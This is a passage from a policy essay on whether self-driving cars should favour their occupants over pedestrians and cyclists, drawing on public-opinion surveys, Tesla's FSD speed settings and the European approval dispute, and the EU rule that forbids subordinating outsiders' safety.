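If riders create the danger and get most of the benefit, perhaps the car should favour people outside it. Berkey suggests that it may be wrong for a car to swerve into a single pedestrian even when that is the only way to save several occupants. Koopman and Widen's requirements for self-driving car safety include being safer than human drivers overall and, separately, not shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. A fleet could therefore reduce total deaths and still not meet their requirements.

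Priority for outsiders can also vary in strength. There is a good case for using it as a tie-breaker, because when the risks are equal, it is fairer for the harm to fall on the person who chose to bring a heavy machine onto the road. Absolute priority for outsiders is as implausible as absolute priority for occupants. In Lawlor's example of a truck in the path of a car with five people aboard, it would mean accepting 1.8 expected deaths to spare one person on the pavement a 1% risk.

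A modest multiplier is more reasonable, but it can increase total deaths. In the earlier case of the cyclist and the lorry, moving over lowered her risk of death by 3 in a million. A car that counts her 1.5 times as heavily as its occupant will move even if this raises the occupant's risk by 4 in a million, and over many such passes more people will die than if it had not moved. Whoever sets the multiplier has to believe that fairness to cyclists justifies those extra deaths.

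People in other cars have a weaker claim to come first, since they too have chosen to bring a dangerous vehicle onto the road. Berkey would give them equal weight with the occupants of self-driving cars as long as many of them cannot afford the safer option. If self-driving became as cheap as driving, he thinks its users could fairly have their cars favour them somewhat over people who still chose to drive themselves. That would be an argument for a modest occupant multiplier, but only against other drivers, and it would give the car no reason to pass closer to a cyclist.

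## What people say they want and what they would buy

A fair weighting protects nobody if people refuse to ride in cars that use it. The belief that buyers would refuse an impartial car comes largely from six online surveys that Bonnefon and colleagues ran between June and November 2015. They recruited 1,928 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each.

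| Survey | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a family member rides with you? | 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
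| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points among several algorithms? | A car that kills its passenger to save ten got 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for the respondent's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? | Average agreement was below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a car with and without such a law? | 59 out of 100 without it, 21 with it |

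The scores for surveys 3, 4 and 6 are medians. People approved of cars that minimise deaths and were happy for others to own them, but were less keen to buy one themselves. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring such cars, although they objected less to a law that bound software than to one that bound human drivers. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the large gap in the sixth survey reflected opinion on a very new issue and might not last.

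In the second survey, few people would sacrifice the passenger to save one pedestrian, but the preference for sacrifice was strong when the car could save five. Many respondents may therefore have counted the passenger as worth more than one pedestrian but fewer than five. Others may have disliked making the car swerve, which would also lead them to spare the passenger when only one pedestrian was at risk.

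The buying questions offered only extreme choices. In the third survey, the protective car would kill 10 or 20 pedestrians to save the people inside. A car that counted each occupant as 1.5 people would have sacrificed its occupants in these scenarios, as an impartial car would. So if the answers show that buyers would reject an impartial car, the same is true of a moderately protective one.

Imagining a relative in the car also affected people's answers. Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, points out that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred to buy the car that minimised deaths. Kahl adds that most cars carry only one person, and that a full car would rarely sacrifice its occupants.

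*Commentary: The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, a published reply, attributes part of the conflict to the questions. It argues that the scenarios gave only partial information, and that asking people to rate their relative willingness to own each car does not fully capture whether they would buy one. Someone can prefer a protective car to an impartial one and still be willing to buy either.

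### The Moral Machine

The best-known survey on self-driving cars is an online game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each player saw 13 scenes in which a car's brakes had failed, and chose which of two groups would die. The scenes varied nine factors at once, including the characters' ages, their number, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians.

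For each of the nine preferences, the researchers calculated how much more often players spared one kind of character than the other. Players spared the young over the old roughly three times in four, a difference of 49 percentage points. The smallest preference, for leaving the car on its course, was 6 points, or about 53 to 47. The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was the second smallest, and Awad and colleagues call it weak.

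Most of the scenes had equal numbers on each side, so this preference mainly shows whom players chose to save when the same number would die either way. They slightly favoured people outside the car, whereas few people in the 2015 survey would sacrifice a passenger for one pedestrian. One possible reason for the difference is that the Moral Machine varied which group would die if the car did nothing, so a dislike of swerving could not be mistaken for a preference for passengers.

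Basing a law on this result would be a mistake. The players had heard of the game and wanted to play it, and about 70% of those who gave their sex were men. A huge sample makes the estimate precise but doesn't correct for who chose to take part. In their supplementary analysis, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the country's age, sex, income and education. Of the nine effects, only the preference for pedestrians changed direction or rank.

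Awad and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers should not treat their data as the final word, but suggest that the players resemble the people likely to adopt self-driving cars first. The data might therefore help a carmaker with marketing, but a law on how these cars treat pedestrians also has to consider people who will never buy one.

The game also forced players to choose. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) describes follow-up surveys in which people could say that the car should ignore a characteristic. About 93% wanted it to ignore gender and 85% wanted it to ignore social status, although Moral Machine players had favoured women and people of higher status. Similarly, a forced choice could show a small preference for pedestrians even if many people would rather treat both sides alike.

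### Who people think should decide

Surveys have asked what a car should do much more often than who should decide. An early exception was a small 2014 poll of Robohub readers, run by the Open Roboethics initiative, a Canadian research group, after Millar's tunnel article. In the poll, 44% said the passenger should decide, 33% chose lawmakers and only 12% chose the manufacturer or designer. The respondents were readers of a robotics site who had just read an article arguing for the passenger, so the result is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

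The 2015 surveys are a poor guide to who people think should decide, because Bonnefon and colleagues asked only about laws that would make cars minimise deaths. Even when respondents imagined that they alone would die to save ten pedestrians, their average support for such laws was probably between 36 and 48 out of 100. Someone who opposed these laws might have wanted owners to choose, or wanted a law that made every car protect its passengers.

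Takaguchi and colleagues looked more directly at personal settings by surveying 186 people in Britain in spring 2021 and 346 in Japan the following winter. Participants could choose a car that always saves its occupants, one that always saves pedestrians, one that saves the most people, or one that picks at random.

| Choice for the respondent's own car | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the most people | 45.7% | 24.6% |
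| Saves occupants | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Saves pedestrians | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Saves occupants, if a young relative often rides in it | 57% | 40.2% |
| Saves pedestrians, if a young relative often walks | 50% | 74.3% |

These respondents mostly wanted the same program in their own car as in everyone else's. When asked which program all cars should have, 55.3% in Britain chose saving the most people and 54.6% in Japan chose saving pedestrians. Fewer than a quarter in either country would have bought the car that protects its occupants until the researchers mentioned a relative riding in it. Mentioning a relative on foot shifted answers toward protecting pedestrians, so the changes reflect loyalty to relatives rather than a settled wish to protect occupants.

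Takaguchi and colleagues see the Japanese result as consistent with the Moral Machine, and describe players in its "Eastern" group of countries as keener to save pedestrians. But Awad and colleagues reported that the weak preference for pedestrians was about the same in all three of their country groups. Japan may well differ from Britain on this question, but the evidence is one survey of volunteers from a freelance-work site.

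### What a mandate did to willingness to buy

Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that a personal setting would persuade the most people to buy self-driving cars. They asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they were to buy one, and then to rate it again for a world in which every car had the same program.

| Program in every car | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 5.13 | 5.66 |
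| Saves the most people | 4.14 | 4.17 |
| Saves occupants | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Saves pedestrians | 3.58 | 4.77 |

Willingness to buy fell under every mandate. However, participants answered the first question after learning that self-driving cars might prevent more than 90% of accidents, but before reading anything about cars choosing whom to save. Some of the fall may come from learning that the car could kill them or somebody else, regardless of who sets the rule. The researchers never asked how likely people were to buy a car with an adjustable setting, so they had to infer the advantage of choice.

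Comparing the mandates with each other avoids some of this problem. In Britain, 76.9% of participants said they would probably buy a car under at least one of the three mandates, but only 47% said so for the most popular one, saving occupants. In Japan the figures were 78.9% and 60%. Sales might therefore be considerably higher if everyone could have their preferred program. But participants were imagining that every other car had that program too. With personal settings, other owners would also choose, and some of their cars could put participants in danger as pedestrians.

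A law requiring every car to save the most people put British and Japanese respondents off buying a self-driving car about as much as a law requiring every car to save its occupants. Their answers suggest that regulators would not attract more buyers by requiring cars to put occupants first.

### What people would pay for protection

Asking about prices makes people give something up, at least hypothetically. Takaguchi and colleagues had each participant choose between two cars at a time, with different programs and prices, from £15,000 to £23,000 in Britain and the yen equivalent in Japan. From the choices across 36 such pairs, they estimated how much money a change of program was worth.

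The average British participant would have needed a discount of about £3,170 to choose a car that saves its occupants over one that saves the most people, and the average Japanese participant about £6,470. Japanese participants would have paid £4,180 extra on average for a car that saves pedestrians, while British participants would have needed £10,700 off to accept one. Preferences also varied widely within each country. About 35% of the British sample and 30% of the Japanese preferred saving occupants to saving the most people, which could be enough demand for a maker to sell such cars profitably.

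By contrast, Takaguchi and colleagues report that Liu and Liu's 2021 survey of 580 people in China found that participants judged cars that protect their occupants and cars that minimise deaths about equally, but would pay more for the protective ones. Attitudes in China, Britain and Japan may really differ, but the survey questions also differed, which could explain the contrasting results.

*Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) shows how much the wording can matter. Sui asked 460 people in China about four programs for a car with failed brakes heading for five pedestrians. About 44% said they would buy a car that sacrifices the few to save the many, and 42% would buy an "egoist" car that sacrifices pedestrians to protect its owner. But 77% would buy a "hybrid", which puts the owner first whenever the owner is at risk and otherwise saves the larger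 number of pedestrians.

When its owner's life is at stake, the hybrid does exactly what the egoist car does, and it matches the egoist position on the ethical knob. Sui mentioned sacrificing pedestrians when describing the egoist program, but emphasised balance and saving the majority when describing the hybrid. Participants also saw the hybrid last, after three less comfortable options. A maker could probably raise or lower demand for the same software by 30 percentage points by describing it differently.

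### What has held up since 2015

Studies have repeatedly found that people approve of saving the greater number. Takaguchi and colleagues list 13 studies by other researchers, some of which used virtual reality or driving simulators. In all but one, people mainly preferred to save the most lives, although in a few they favoured pedestrians when the numbers were close. Researchers asked what people would buy in only two of the 13.

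The gap between what people approve of and what they would buy has held up less well. In Sui's survey, 56% of respondents would design the car that saves the greater number and 44% would buy it, but the egoist car, which puts its occupants first, was no more popular with buyers. In Britain and Japan the gap was small until the researchers mentioned relatives.

The effect of viewpoint is more consistent. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) asked people to decide as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. In four experiments, people tended to protect whichever role they had been given, though they became more willing to minimise deaths as more lives were at stake. A fifth experiment found no sign that participants were giving answers to make themselves look good. Although the same people are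 usually both car buyers and pedestrians, a survey will therefore get answers more protective of occupants if it asks them to think as buyers than if it asks them to think as pedestrians.

### From answers to purchases

In all these surveys, participants answered questions about a future that almost none of them had experienced, and in most they were told for certain who would die. People answer differently when the outcome is uncertain. Kahl describes an experiment by Meder and colleagues in which a car could stay in its lane, with a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of hitting a pedestrian, or swerve and perhaps hit a bystander. When participants didn't know the bystander's risk, most wanted a self-driving car to stay in its lane even if it had an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian. They were more willing to let a human driver swerve. No occupant was at risk in this experiment, but it suggests that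 support for swerving to save the greater number depends partly on being told exactly what will happen.

Azim Shariff, a researcher on both the 2015 surveys and the Moral Machine, told Inside Science that similar trade-offs emerge over millions of ordinary driving situations. He called this the "statistical trolley problem". He is right, but people may feel differently about those trade-offs. Someone who would never buy a car that might drive her into a wall may not care about an extra one-in-a-million risk, just as she takes a slightly riskier road to save five minutes.

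The prices people gave confirm that they weren't thinking about risks of that size. The British government values preventing a road death at roughly £2 million, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth about £2. At that rate, paying £10,700 to avoid a car that always saves pedestrians makes sense only if the car adds a risk of about 5,350 in a million. Over ten years of ownership, that is 535 in a million a year, more than 20 times the average British person's yearly risk of dying on the roads. The £10,700 estimate is also higher than the largest price difference participants saw, £8,000. They were probably expressing how strongly they disliked the idea of the car, and when actually buying a car they would have to weigh that dislike against real money.

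Sales of heavy vehicles give some support to the worry that people will buy protection at others' expense, but those buyers could see what they were getting. Waymo's passengers ride without being told how the software would weigh their lives against a pedestrian's. Their behaviour shows that people will accept an unknown weighting, but not that they would accept one they had been told was impartial. Some of them may assume that the car would protect them first. In the 2015 surveys, people expected future cars to favour passengers more than they thought the cars should.

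### Whether an impartial rule would put off enough people to matter

In the earlier example of a town with 100 road deaths a year, a compulsory impartial rule increased total deaths if it put off more than about 1.1% of the people who would otherwise have bought a self-driving car. None of these surveys could detect such a small effect. With 186 participants, the British figure of 47% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Narrowing that to one point would take a random sample of roughly 9,600 people, who would still be answering a hypothetical question.

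An impartial rule would probably do very little to keep people from riding in robotaxis. Riders commit to only one trip at a time, and if the rule covered every operator, they couldn't switch to a robotaxi that protected them more. General fear of the technology is likely to be a much bigger obstacle. Kahl cites a survey in which 78% of Americans were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, though the survey was done years before most of them could have tried one.

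Private buyers are harder to predict. A new law would bring headlines about cars programmed to kill their owners, which could plausibly put off more than one buyer in a hundred for a while. A law that let cars count each occupant as 1.5 people would bring the same headlines, because those cars would still sacrifice one occupant to save two pedestrians. A legislature could avoid these headlines only by letting cars give their occupants near-absolute priority, which is the hardest kind of priority to defend and would bring worse headlines about pedestrians.

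How makers present the rule may matter more than a small change in the weighting. Kahl reports that Shariff and colleagues suggest emphasising the car's overall safety and how rarely it would face such a choice. They also suggest making impartial cars recognisable, like the Toyota Prius, so that owners can show others they have bought a considerate car. That could attract some buyers, especially in a country like Japan, where most people surveyed already wanted to put pedestrians first.

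A robotaxi company could test much of this cheaply. It could tell riders in one city, as they book, that its cars give equal weight to people inside and outside, say nothing in a similar city, and compare how many riders complete the booking. This would measure what people do when they know the weighting, though the result would not apply perfectly to families buying a car.

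## What has happened where drivers can choose how the car drives

Tesla lets drivers choose how fast and how assertively its software drives, and that choice changes the danger to everyone nearby. No carmaker is known to sell a car with a setting for how it weighs its occupants against people outside.

Drivers' choices can show how people use a control over everyday risk, but not whether they would turn an ethical knob towards egoism. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance, so a human must watch the road and stays legally responsible. A driver who picks a fast setting is mostly giving up some of everyone's safety, including his own, to save time. None of the settings specifies whom the car should protect when it can't avoid a crash.

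### Tesla's five profiles

In earlier versions of Tesla's FSD, drivers set the car's maximum speed themselves. In 2025, Tesla replaced that control in version 14 with five profiles: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. According to the trade site Just Auto, they range from driving under the speed limit to exceeding it most aggressively. The profile also affects how often the car overtakes and changes lanes, so drivers can't choose more speed without accepting more lane changes.

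Many owners disliked the change. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026) that some found Standard too fast, while others found that Mad Max sometimes drove below the limit. A profile could behave differently after a software update. Some owners said they often had to switch FSD off because the car drove at the wrong speed. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, indicated that the old maximum-speed setting would not return and called it an "anti pattern", a programmers' term for a solution that looks sensible but causes trouble.

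Millar wanted occupants to give informed consent to how their car behaves, which is difficult if an update can change what a driving profile does. The driver chooses the profile, but Tesla decides how the car drives under it, and the driver still pays the fine if the car speeds.

The best evidence of what drivers want would be how often they use each profile. Complaints are a poor substitute because satisfied owners have little reason to post. The complaints do suggest that not all drivers want to go faster, since some drivers thought Standard was already too fast. Tesla's published safety figures don't help, because its *Article 39* page, which presents the company's evidence to European regulators, breaks down collision rates by road type, period and whether FSD was driving, but not by profile.

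### Mad Max and the American regulator

Tesla launched the current Mad Max profile in October 2025, reviving a name it had used in 2018 for its most aggressive lane-change setting. The new profile drove faster and changed lanes more often than the other profiles. Some drivers reported on social media that it could exceed posted limits, and NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, asked Tesla for information. Tesla did not immediately answer questions from Reuters, which reported that the company had reposted a description of the car weaving through traffic "at an incredible pace" that recommended the mode to anyone running late.

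Earlier sections discussed whether carmakers would advertise that their cars protect occupants at other people's expense. Tesla's repost suggests that promising drivers a quicker journey is an easier way to sell cars that put outsiders at extra risk. The carmaker doesn't have to mention pedestrians, and the driver can feel the benefit on every trip.

NHTSA said that the driver is "fully responsible" for the car and for obeying traffic law. But earlier that month, before it asked about Mad Max, it had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a Tesla using FSD had gone through a red light and then crashed. The reports concerned FSD in general. Tesla did not withdraw Mad Max after the agency's questions, and it was still one of the five profiles in August 2026.

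NHTSA's investigation of Tesla fits Lin's point that makers are responsible for the options they offer, since the agency would have little reason to investigate the company if drivers alone were responsible. A driver can be liable for a particular instance of speeding, and the maker can also be at fault for selling a mode that makes speeding routine.

### What a small excess means for a pedestrian

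A widely used risk curve, which Rosén and Sander fitted to German accident data in 2009, gives an adult pedestrian's chance of dying when the front of a car hits her at v km/h:

1/(1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

A pedestrian hit by a car at 50 km/h has about an 8% risk of dying. The familiar 20% figure for 30 mph, which Davnall considered a simplification, is higher partly because older studies included too many severe crashes.

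The table applies the curve to a street with a 50 km/h limit. The last column assumes that a pedestrian steps out at exactly the distance a car needs to stop from 50 km/h, and that every car brakes immediately and equally hard.

| Excess over the limit | Speed | Her risk of death if the car doesn't brake | What happens if it brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 km/h | 8% | Stops just in time |
| 10% | 55 km/h | 12% | Hits her at 23 km/h (risk of death under 1%) |
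| 50% | 75 km/h | 46% | Hits her at 56 km/h (risk of death 13%) |

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the car doing 55 km/h hits her at √(55² − 50²), or about 23 km/h, as shown in the last column. The extra 5 km/h turns a near miss into a collision that could break her leg.

A belted occupant hardly feels that collision, because the car is so much heavier than the pedestrian. Occupants are in more danger from crashes with trees and lorries, and their risk in those crashes also rises steeply with speed. But on a street full of pedestrians, most of the extra danger is to people outside the car. The occupants save at most 65 seconds over 10 km.

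The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, has estimated that lowering average speeds by 1 km/h on all EU roads would save around 2,000 lives a year (cited in Global Road Safety Facility, 2023). Many of the people saved would be car occupants.

### The dispute in Europe

Tesla does not offer the five profiles in Europe, but it gave drivers there two other functions. Speed Offset let the driver choose how far the car could exceed the speed limit, originally up to 50%. Contextual Max Speed lets the software exceed the detected limit to keep up with traffic.

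RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD on 10 April 2026. The system did not fully comply with the UN regulation on driver assistance, which applies in the EU, so RDW used an exemption for new technology. In the presentation *ADAS L2 developments*, RDW officials Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) explain that a maker seeking this exemption must show why its technology is incompatible with the existing rules and prove that it is at least as safe as those rules require. These requirements do not cover how the remaining risk is divided between occupants and everyone else. The approval initially applies only in the Netherlands. Other countries can recognise it, and member states then vote on extending it across the EU, which requires the support of 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

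RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment, including over 1,000 test runs by the agency itself. RDW also made Tesla report on safety every month instead of every year. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands without what RDW called relevant incidents. That is reassuring about common failures but not about deaths, because Dutch roads have roughly one death for every 200 million km driven. Ordinary drivers would probably have driven 24 million km without a death too.

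The Swedish Transport Administration objected within three weeks. In a 30 April letter obtained by Reuters (Claims Journal, 2026), it recommended that member states vote against FSD unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits. It argued that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine the law and the safety benefits of automation. Estonia shared the concern about speeding but approved FSD because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility, and Denmark's road authority said obeying the limit was the driver's job.

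InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* points out that drivers can already set cruise control above the limit. But a driver using ordinary cruise control has to slow the car down himself when he enters a village at 80 km/h. If he sets an offset instead, the car can exceed each new limit by the same proportion, including the limit outside a school, without him choosing again.

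In an April letter, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC also objected that the EU committee making the decision meets behind closed doors and gives outside groups no formal chance to comment. Yet if the committee authorises the exemption, the European Commission must propose changes to the driver-assistance rules. Gouweleeuw and Mostert expect a public discussion, but only after approval, which is late for pedestrians and cyclists, who will have to share the road with these cars whatever the discussion concludes.

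On 29 September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) added a legal argument and called on the Commission and member states to reject both speed functions. Tesla lists five exemptions it requested from the driver-assistance rules. One covers Contextual Max Speed, but none mentions letting the driver choose a speed above the limit. Speed Offset therefore presumably has to comply with the ordinary rules, and ETSC argues that it does not.

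Tesla then conceded much of this. On 3 November RDW approved changes Tesla had requested, including a cut in the largest offset a driver could choose from 50% to 10%, as Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The offset also returns to zero whenever the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). Germany had promised to vote for approval if Tesla capped the offset at 10% and renamed the system, which is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

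Finland, which had also raised concerns, recognised the Dutch approval soon afterwards, according to *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system* (Vimal, 2026). On 16 November RDW approved further restrictions, including a requirement to keep hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, according to *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026).

The EU postponed a meeting to 15 December, when member states may vote on Tesla's system, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reported on 2 December that the Commission was drafting a decision and that everyone involved still thought further technical changes were needed. Two days later France, which had at first opposed the system, said it would vote in favour. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving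 Technology at EU Level* (2026) calls French support crucial because most countries that had already approved the system were small. If the vote fails, the existing national approvals lapse after six months.

### Tesla's reasons

Tesla's main defence of Speed Offset is that the human driver is in control and can take over at any time. This defence holds only if the driver knows the limit. In July the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be drove a Model 3 for about 400 km with the offset at zero and Contextual Max Speed off. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches of Brussels road with a 30 km/h limit. Its top speed on those 16 averaged 44 km/h. On the German curve, a pedestrian hit by a car has about a 1.5% risk of death at 30 km/h and 5% at 44 km/h.

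The car also displayed a limit that was too high on roughly 90% of the stretches, sometimes just after recognising the correct sign. A driver who trusted the screen would have had no reason to intervene. A driver who had set the car to exceed the limit by 10% might have made things worse, because a car that misread a 30 km/h limit as 50 would then drive at 55.

The group tested one car with one version of the software on roads it had selected, so the test doesn't show how often Teslas speed in general. It does show that a cautious setting doesn't guarantee cautious driving. The group also found that the car generally yielded to pedestrians and cyclists, although it repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids this.

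Tesla has a better argument for Contextual Max Speed, a function that can let the car exceed the speed limit its software detects. If the detected limit is too low, a car that obeys it may drive much more slowly than everyone around it. Tesla randomly sampled 708 cases in which its European test cars had exceeded the detected limit because of this function, then excluded those with slow traffic. In 98% of the remaining 680, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it.

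That comparison leaves out people on foot. Tesla included only moments when another vehicle was travelling the same way, so a lone Tesla passing a pedestrian at night could not be in the sample. The surrounding traffic may also be speeding. ETSC's figures suggest that 35% to 75% of vehicles on urban roads exceed the speed limit, depending on the country. Matching their speed may protect a Tesla's occupants from being hit from behind while making the car more dangerous to anyone crossing the road. If so, a function that Tesla justifies by traffic flow would favour occupants over pedestrians.

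Tesla also cites its overall record. In *Europe*, Alvarez (2026) reports the company's figure of 5.2 times fewer collisions than with manual driving, over 65 million km in five European countries. This record deserves some weight, but also caution. newmobility.news' *Reuters* (2026) reports that Reuters found a Tesla presentation used during the European approval process overstated the system's safety benefits. Tesla acknowledges on its evidence page that its fleet comparisons don't control for congestion, weather or time of day. The page gives airbag deployment as an example of a severe collision, but a car can kill a pedestrian without setting off an airbag.

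Even if a perfect comparison showed that the software injures fewer people than human drivers do, it would not justify the offset, because the same software might injure fewer still if it kept to the speed limit.

### A default that resets

The changes RDW approved resemble Formosa's proposal of a required default that users can change within limits. They are stricter in one respect, because a driver who wants extra speed has to ask for it again on every trip. Previously, a choice such as 50% carried over between trips, so the driver could forget about it.

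Formosa, however, was looking for a compromise on a question that most legislatures have not settled, whereas they have settled how fast people may drive. A speed limit is already a mandatory setting, and an offset of 10% lets drivers opt out of part of it. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, that offset raises a pedestrian's risk of dying in an unbraked collision by about half and saves the driver roughly a minute in 10 km. Sweden's request to remove the function was therefore more consistent than the compromise, even if many human drivers exceed the limit by at least as much.

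European governments won a large concession in about seven months because they could withhold something Tesla wanted, and because the number they objected to was easy to understand and check. A police officer with a speed gun can tell whether a car is doing 55 or 75. A legal cap on how software weighs a car's occupants against a cyclist would be much harder to enforce, because measuring that weighting would take many carefully designed tests.

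Future settings may be less visible. Tesla is now training FSD to drive the way the people inside prefer, according to 凤凰网. If such a car learned that its driver dislikes waiting behind cyclists, it might start overtaking them sooner, even though the driver never chose that from a menu. A regulator that objected would then have no percentage setting to lower.

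## What the law now requires

The European Union already limits how a driverless vehicle may weigh its occupants against people outside. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. Under point 2.1.1.2 of its Annex II, the protection of life outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside" it. When every option endangers somebody's life, point 2.1.1.1 forbids the software to weight people by personal characteristics.

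### Which vehicles the ban covers

The regulation applies to cars, buses and lorries that need no driver, in three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, running between two fixed points, and parking themselves. A robotaxi that serves one city falls under the first use. A family car with a steering wheel could also qualify if it drove itself without supervision inside such an area. A separate UN rule covers cars whose driver must be ready to take over, and other rules cover driver assistance systems such as Tesla's.

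Few vehicles on European roads can be subject to the ban so far, because makers may register only 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting that limit, but only for cars that park themselves. It caps their speed at 30 km/h while parking and requires them to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. The amendment does not change the two points on weighting.

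### What makers and users may not do

A maker that sold a car with an egoist setting would break the conditions of its approval. Locking the setting behind a paid upgrade would not avoid this, because the maker must declare every automated function present in the car at production, including those switched off. The regulation places no duty on occupants, but they would have no lawful egoist setting to choose. The car must also resist unauthorised access, which makes it harder for owners to install their own weighting.

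Absolute priority for occupants plainly breaks the rule. Counting each occupant as 1.5 outsiders also breaks it on a natural reading, because the car would expose a cyclist to a larger danger to spare its occupant a smaller one. For the same reason, it looks weak to argue, as a maker might, that "subordinated" means ranked below in every case and that a modest multiplier does not do this. It is doubtful that the rule allows even a tie-breaker in favour of occupants.

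The second ban also seems to rule out giving less weight to people at fault, as the Munich planner does for a cyclist who has run a red light. The first ban doesn't apply, because running a red light is not a personal characteristic, but the second has no exception for people who caused the danger.

Age is harder to classify. A car must not weight people by personal characteristics, yet it should take account of how vulnerable they are. The same impact is more likely to kill a woman of 80 than a woman of 30, and the regulation calls for special attention to children and prams in car parks. One way to reconcile these provisions is to let software use age to predict an injury but not to decide how much a life is worth. A cautious maker could avoid the problem by having the software consider only whether someone is on foot, on a bicycle or inside a vehicle.

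### What the ban leaves open

The European rule only prohibits a maker from putting occupants first. It does not require equal weight, so a car that counted each outsider as 1.5 occupants would comply. The altruist half of the ethical knob, from 0 to 0.5, would remain available.

The rule is also unclear about numbers. Suppose a driverless shuttle carries four people. If it stays on course, it will hit two pedestrians, each with a 50% chance of dying. If it swerves, each occupant has a 30% chance of dying.

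- Adding up expected deaths gives 1.0 for staying and 1.2 for swerving, so the shuttle stays.
- Comparing the risk to each person gives 50% for a pedestrian and 30% for an occupant, so the shuttle swerves.

A maker could defend either choice. The pedestrians' families would argue that the shuttle had subordinated their protection by staying on course, and the maker would answer that it had counted every life once. The regulation requires the vehicle to minimise risks to occupants and other road users. The legal scholar Kirchmair (2023) writes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that whether this includes steering towards a smaller group to save a larger one depends on interpretation.

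There is a more serious gap in the rules for ordinary driving. The ban on favouring occupants appears in the part of Annex II on emergencies. For normal traffic, the regulation requires "appropriate distances" from other road users and the highest priority for human life, but does not distinguish occupants from people outside. A car that regularly passed a little too close to cyclists to stay clear of lorries might therefore break no specific rule. A court could still apply the ban more widely, because its wording is not limited to emergencies.

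Some of the regulation's technical requirements use numbers to divide everyday risk between a car's occupants and people outside it. When a car turns across oncoming traffic, it must leave an approaching driver enough time to react in 1.5 seconds and then brake no harder than 3 metres per second squared. This limits how much the car can inconvenience and endanger other people to save its occupants a wait.

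Another example concerns shuttles with standing passengers, whom hard braking can throw to the floor. If another vehicle cuts in, the regulation assumes that the shuttle will brake at only 2.4 metres per second squared. If a pedestrian or cyclist moves into its path, the regulation assumes 6 metres per second squared, the same as for a vehicle whose passengers all wear seat belts. When the shuttle is closing on a vehicle at 60 km/h, it has to avoid a collision only if the vehicle cuts in at least 3.63 seconds ahead, compared with 1.64 seconds for a vehicle with belted passengers. European regulators have thus accepted a greater risk of hitting another vehicle to protect standing passengers, but not a greater risk to pedestrians or cyclists.

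### How a maker shows that it complies

To get approval, a maker submits documents explaining how its software works and why it is safe. The maker's analysis must cover how the vehicle decides on emergency manoeuvres. The approval authority, a national body like the Dutch RDW, checks parts of the safety argument and tests the vehicle. The maker keeps its most confidential material but must make it available for inspection.

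The Commission's Joint Research Centre published voluntary guidance on these steps, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024). It covers the regulation paragraph by paragraph, but the entry for the paragraph containing the ban on favouring occupants reads "No guidance included". Each authority therefore has to work out for itself what would count as proof of compliance.

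The guidance has much more on total safety, including a discussion of the regulation's example target of one death per 10 million hours of driving. If 1,500 robotaxis each drove ten hours a day, they would cover about 5.5 million hours a year, so they could meet this target with roughly one death every two years, whether the people who died were passengers or pedestrians. The regulation's definition of unreasonable risk also combines occupants and other road users, so a maker can offset a worse result for one group with a better result for the other.

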